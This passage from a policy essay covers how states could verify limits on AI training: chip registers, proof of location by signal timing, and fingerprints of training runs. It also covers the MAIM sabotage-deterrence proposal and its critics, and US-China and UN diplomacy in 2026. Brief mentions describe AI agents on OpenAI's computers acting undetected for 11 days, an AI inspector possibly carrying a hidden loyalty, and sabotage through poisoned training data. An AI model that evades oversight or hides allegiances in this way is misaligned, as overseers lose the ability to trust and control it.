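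| What inspectors check | How they could do it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Count them at the factory and register every buyer | Chips that smugglers have already moved |
| Data centres | Look for buildings, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images | Many small sites, or chips inside an ordinary data centre |
| Location of chips | Time how quickly each chip answers a signal | Chips that nobody registered |
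| Training runs | Repeat small samples of the work and compare the results | Models that someone trained elsewhere or stole |

Power use is hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A foreign government could notice such a site before it was finished. But power use alone doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

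A chip can help prove where it is because no signal travels faster than light. An inspector's computer sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key, and the computer times the reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If the reply takes 4 thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key and puts it in another machine. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest that a treaty relying on one kind of digital signature could suddenly stop working. Chips with replaceable signature methods would be safer.

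To check training, a chip could regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer would later show inspectors its data and the steps between two fingerprints. Inspectors would repeat that part of the training and see whether they got the same result. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of registered chips had done forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time:

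1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Developers would object that inspectors could steal their methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI examine the code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the developer is complying. This would also keep rivals from learning who was ahead, which matters in Armstrong's model. But each state would worry that the other had given the AI inspector a secret loyalty. They would probably have to build it together and each test it, though auditors have a poor record of finding such loyalties.

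New chips could also be designed not to work in very large groups without a valid permit. Bengio wants hardware controls flexible enough to adapt when the rules or the technology change. But whoever issued the permits would have the power to shut down another country's computers. It would be safer to require keys from several governments to grant or withdraw a permit.

Controls built into new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power. If that power keeps doubling every nine months, today's chips will provide only about an eighth of it in 27 months. The first chip registers would still have large gaps, probably the largest in China because of smuggled chips.

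### What could defeat the checks

The biggest long-term problem is that training will require fewer chips. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms halve that number every eight months, about 1,600 chips would be enough in four years. They would need little more than 2 megawatts, which a factory could use without attracting attention. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on training, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

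Checks on chips could therefore protect governments for years, though not decades. The protection would last longer if governments also limited publication of methods that make dangerous training cheaper, but that would bring back the danger of officials controlling research.

A state could cheat on a treaty by stealing the weights of a rival's model and improving it, which would take far fewer chips than starting from nothing. Inspectors who looked only for large training runs would miss this. Good security at the leading companies would therefore make a treaty easier to enforce. The treaty would also have to limit how many copies of the most capable models a state may run and what work they may do, because copies doing AI research could produce the next model.

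Cheating might also leave no physical trace. If a company found a much better algorithm, it could get far ahead using its existing, registered chips. Inspectors would need access to staff and research plans, and employees who reported violations would need protection. Spying would help too, as it did during the Cold War.

Verification is still useful despite these weaknesses. In the worked example, a little less than an even chance of detection was enough. A state that wanted to cheat would have to hide chips, power, staff and results at once, and one mistake could expose it. On the available evidence, governments could probably verify a limit on very large training runs within a few years if they wanted to. They are much further from being able to verify a lasting ban on superhuman AI.

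### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In a joint paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain rivals who don't trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

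A worried state would start by spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a data centre would offer poor protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders could still sabotage it.

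They say that this deterrence already exists and that governments should make it safer. States should agree on what each step means so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres away from cities and avoid attacking ordinary AI services. The threat of sabotage would also give a state a reason to accept inspections, since proof that its project was harmless would protect it from attack.

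Suppose, in the worked example, that successful sabotage knocks the rushing state out of the race and lets its careful rival win. At a 30% risk from rushing, a 23% chance of such sabotage would be enough to make rushing a bad bet. Sabotage deters better than detection alone because a state that cheats loses the race instead of just facing a faster rival. But the calculation leaves out the damage from any war that follows, and much of the criticism starts with that omission.

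In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under MAIM a state must strike first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the catastrophe the policy was meant to prevent. A leader who knows this may press ahead, doubting that a rival would ever do it.

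In the same year, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that a saboteur may not be able to tell when a project has become dangerous, because better algorithms can bring a breakthrough without a new building or a surge in power use. The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection. OpenAI took 11 days to discover what agents on its own computers were doing, and a foreign intelligence service would normally know less than the company itself. The service might strike a harmless project out of fear, or find a dangerous one too late.

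Sabotage may not stop a determined state for long either. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, destroyed around 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on a bomb. An AI developer can recover more easily if it keeps copies of its model's weights elsewhere. Developers threatened with sabotage would also hide their work and could become less willing to pause for safety tests, since a pause would give the saboteur more time.

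The criticisms are strong enough that no government should rely on MAIM as its main plan. It may still discourage the most blatant attempts at world domination, which would need huge data centres for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. MAIM also wouldn't protect citizens from a ruler who used AI against them, because two dictators could leave each other's projects alone and each rule his own country.

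### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Later that week, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that their summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

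The two governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

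Even a modest channel could be useful, because if each government learned about the other's accidents, their estimates of the risk might move closer together. The worked example shows how much depends on that. A warning also takes little effort to send. But a state that admits losing control of an AI also reveals what its AI can do.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi's position is closer to Bengio's, but China is behind and would gain from any rule that slowed the leader. Willingness to let foreign inspectors count their chips would be a better test of both governments. Trump's objection to a world authority doesn't rule this out, because the United States and the Soviet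 Union inspected each other's missiles without creating one.

The leaders of 20 other countries and the European Commission proposed going further in September, when they signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), but the United States and China did not sign it. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, and they asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. They cited recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computers, so such incidents have already changed some leaders' beliefs.

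Two days later, company leaders addressed the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for evaluating frontier AI and verifying what states do. His first suggestion resembles the 1963 test ban, in which governments settled the easier part first, but it would be harder to check because a biological weapons project needs no large data centre.

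In November, a group of countries and companies signed the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that Canada's list had six countries, ten companies, and non-profits including LawZero, and that others could still sign. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

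The companies promised to install ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which is valuable because the most capable models may never reach the public. But the companies will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Call sets no common limit on training and no penalty for breaking a promise. It covers misuse and loss of control but not a government or company using an obedient AI to dominate others, which is half of Bengio's concern.

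Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to create, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A year is enough to agree on common definitions and a way to report incidents, but it is probably too short for a binding treaty with inspectors, unless an accident frightens both the US and Chinese governments.

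The industry might not be united against limits on AI development. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. A limit that bound all AI companies could benefit one that fears its rivals, but it would reduce a chipmaker's sales.

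### What countries without frontier AI can do

Most countries cannot join the race, but some control things the racers need. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply essential materials, and Taiwan has the foundry that makes almost all AI chips. These three governments could make new chips easier to track by blocking supplies to factories that did not register their output. They would risk retaliation from the United States or China, and Taiwan depends on American protection. They would be more likely to succeed if they acted together and had the support of at least one of the two powers.

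Countries that neither side regards as a rival could also help with inspections. From 2007, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, worked with Britain on ways to confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without revealing its design. AI inspectors must similarly check a model without learning how to build it. Norway or Singapore could host a laboratory where American and Chinese engineers try to defeat each other's inspection methods. This work could start before any treaty, and it would shorten the delay if the two powers later wanted one.

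Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke proposed that groups of neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips, though Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives no figure for their size. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted all countries to be free to develop and try out AI as they see fit. A few thousand chips would not be enough to train a frontier model, but they would let local experts test foreign models before hospitals or ministries bought them. The countries would then depend less on developers' claims and could report dangerous behaviour to everyone else.

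Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and AI models, and that France intended to join the frontier race. Independent testing would help restrain those leading the race. But in Armstrong's model, adding another team at the frontier usually makes disaster more likely, especially if it is as hostile to the others as they are to each other. Smaller countries would contribute more to an agreement by becoming competent inspectors and dependable suppliers than by joining the race.
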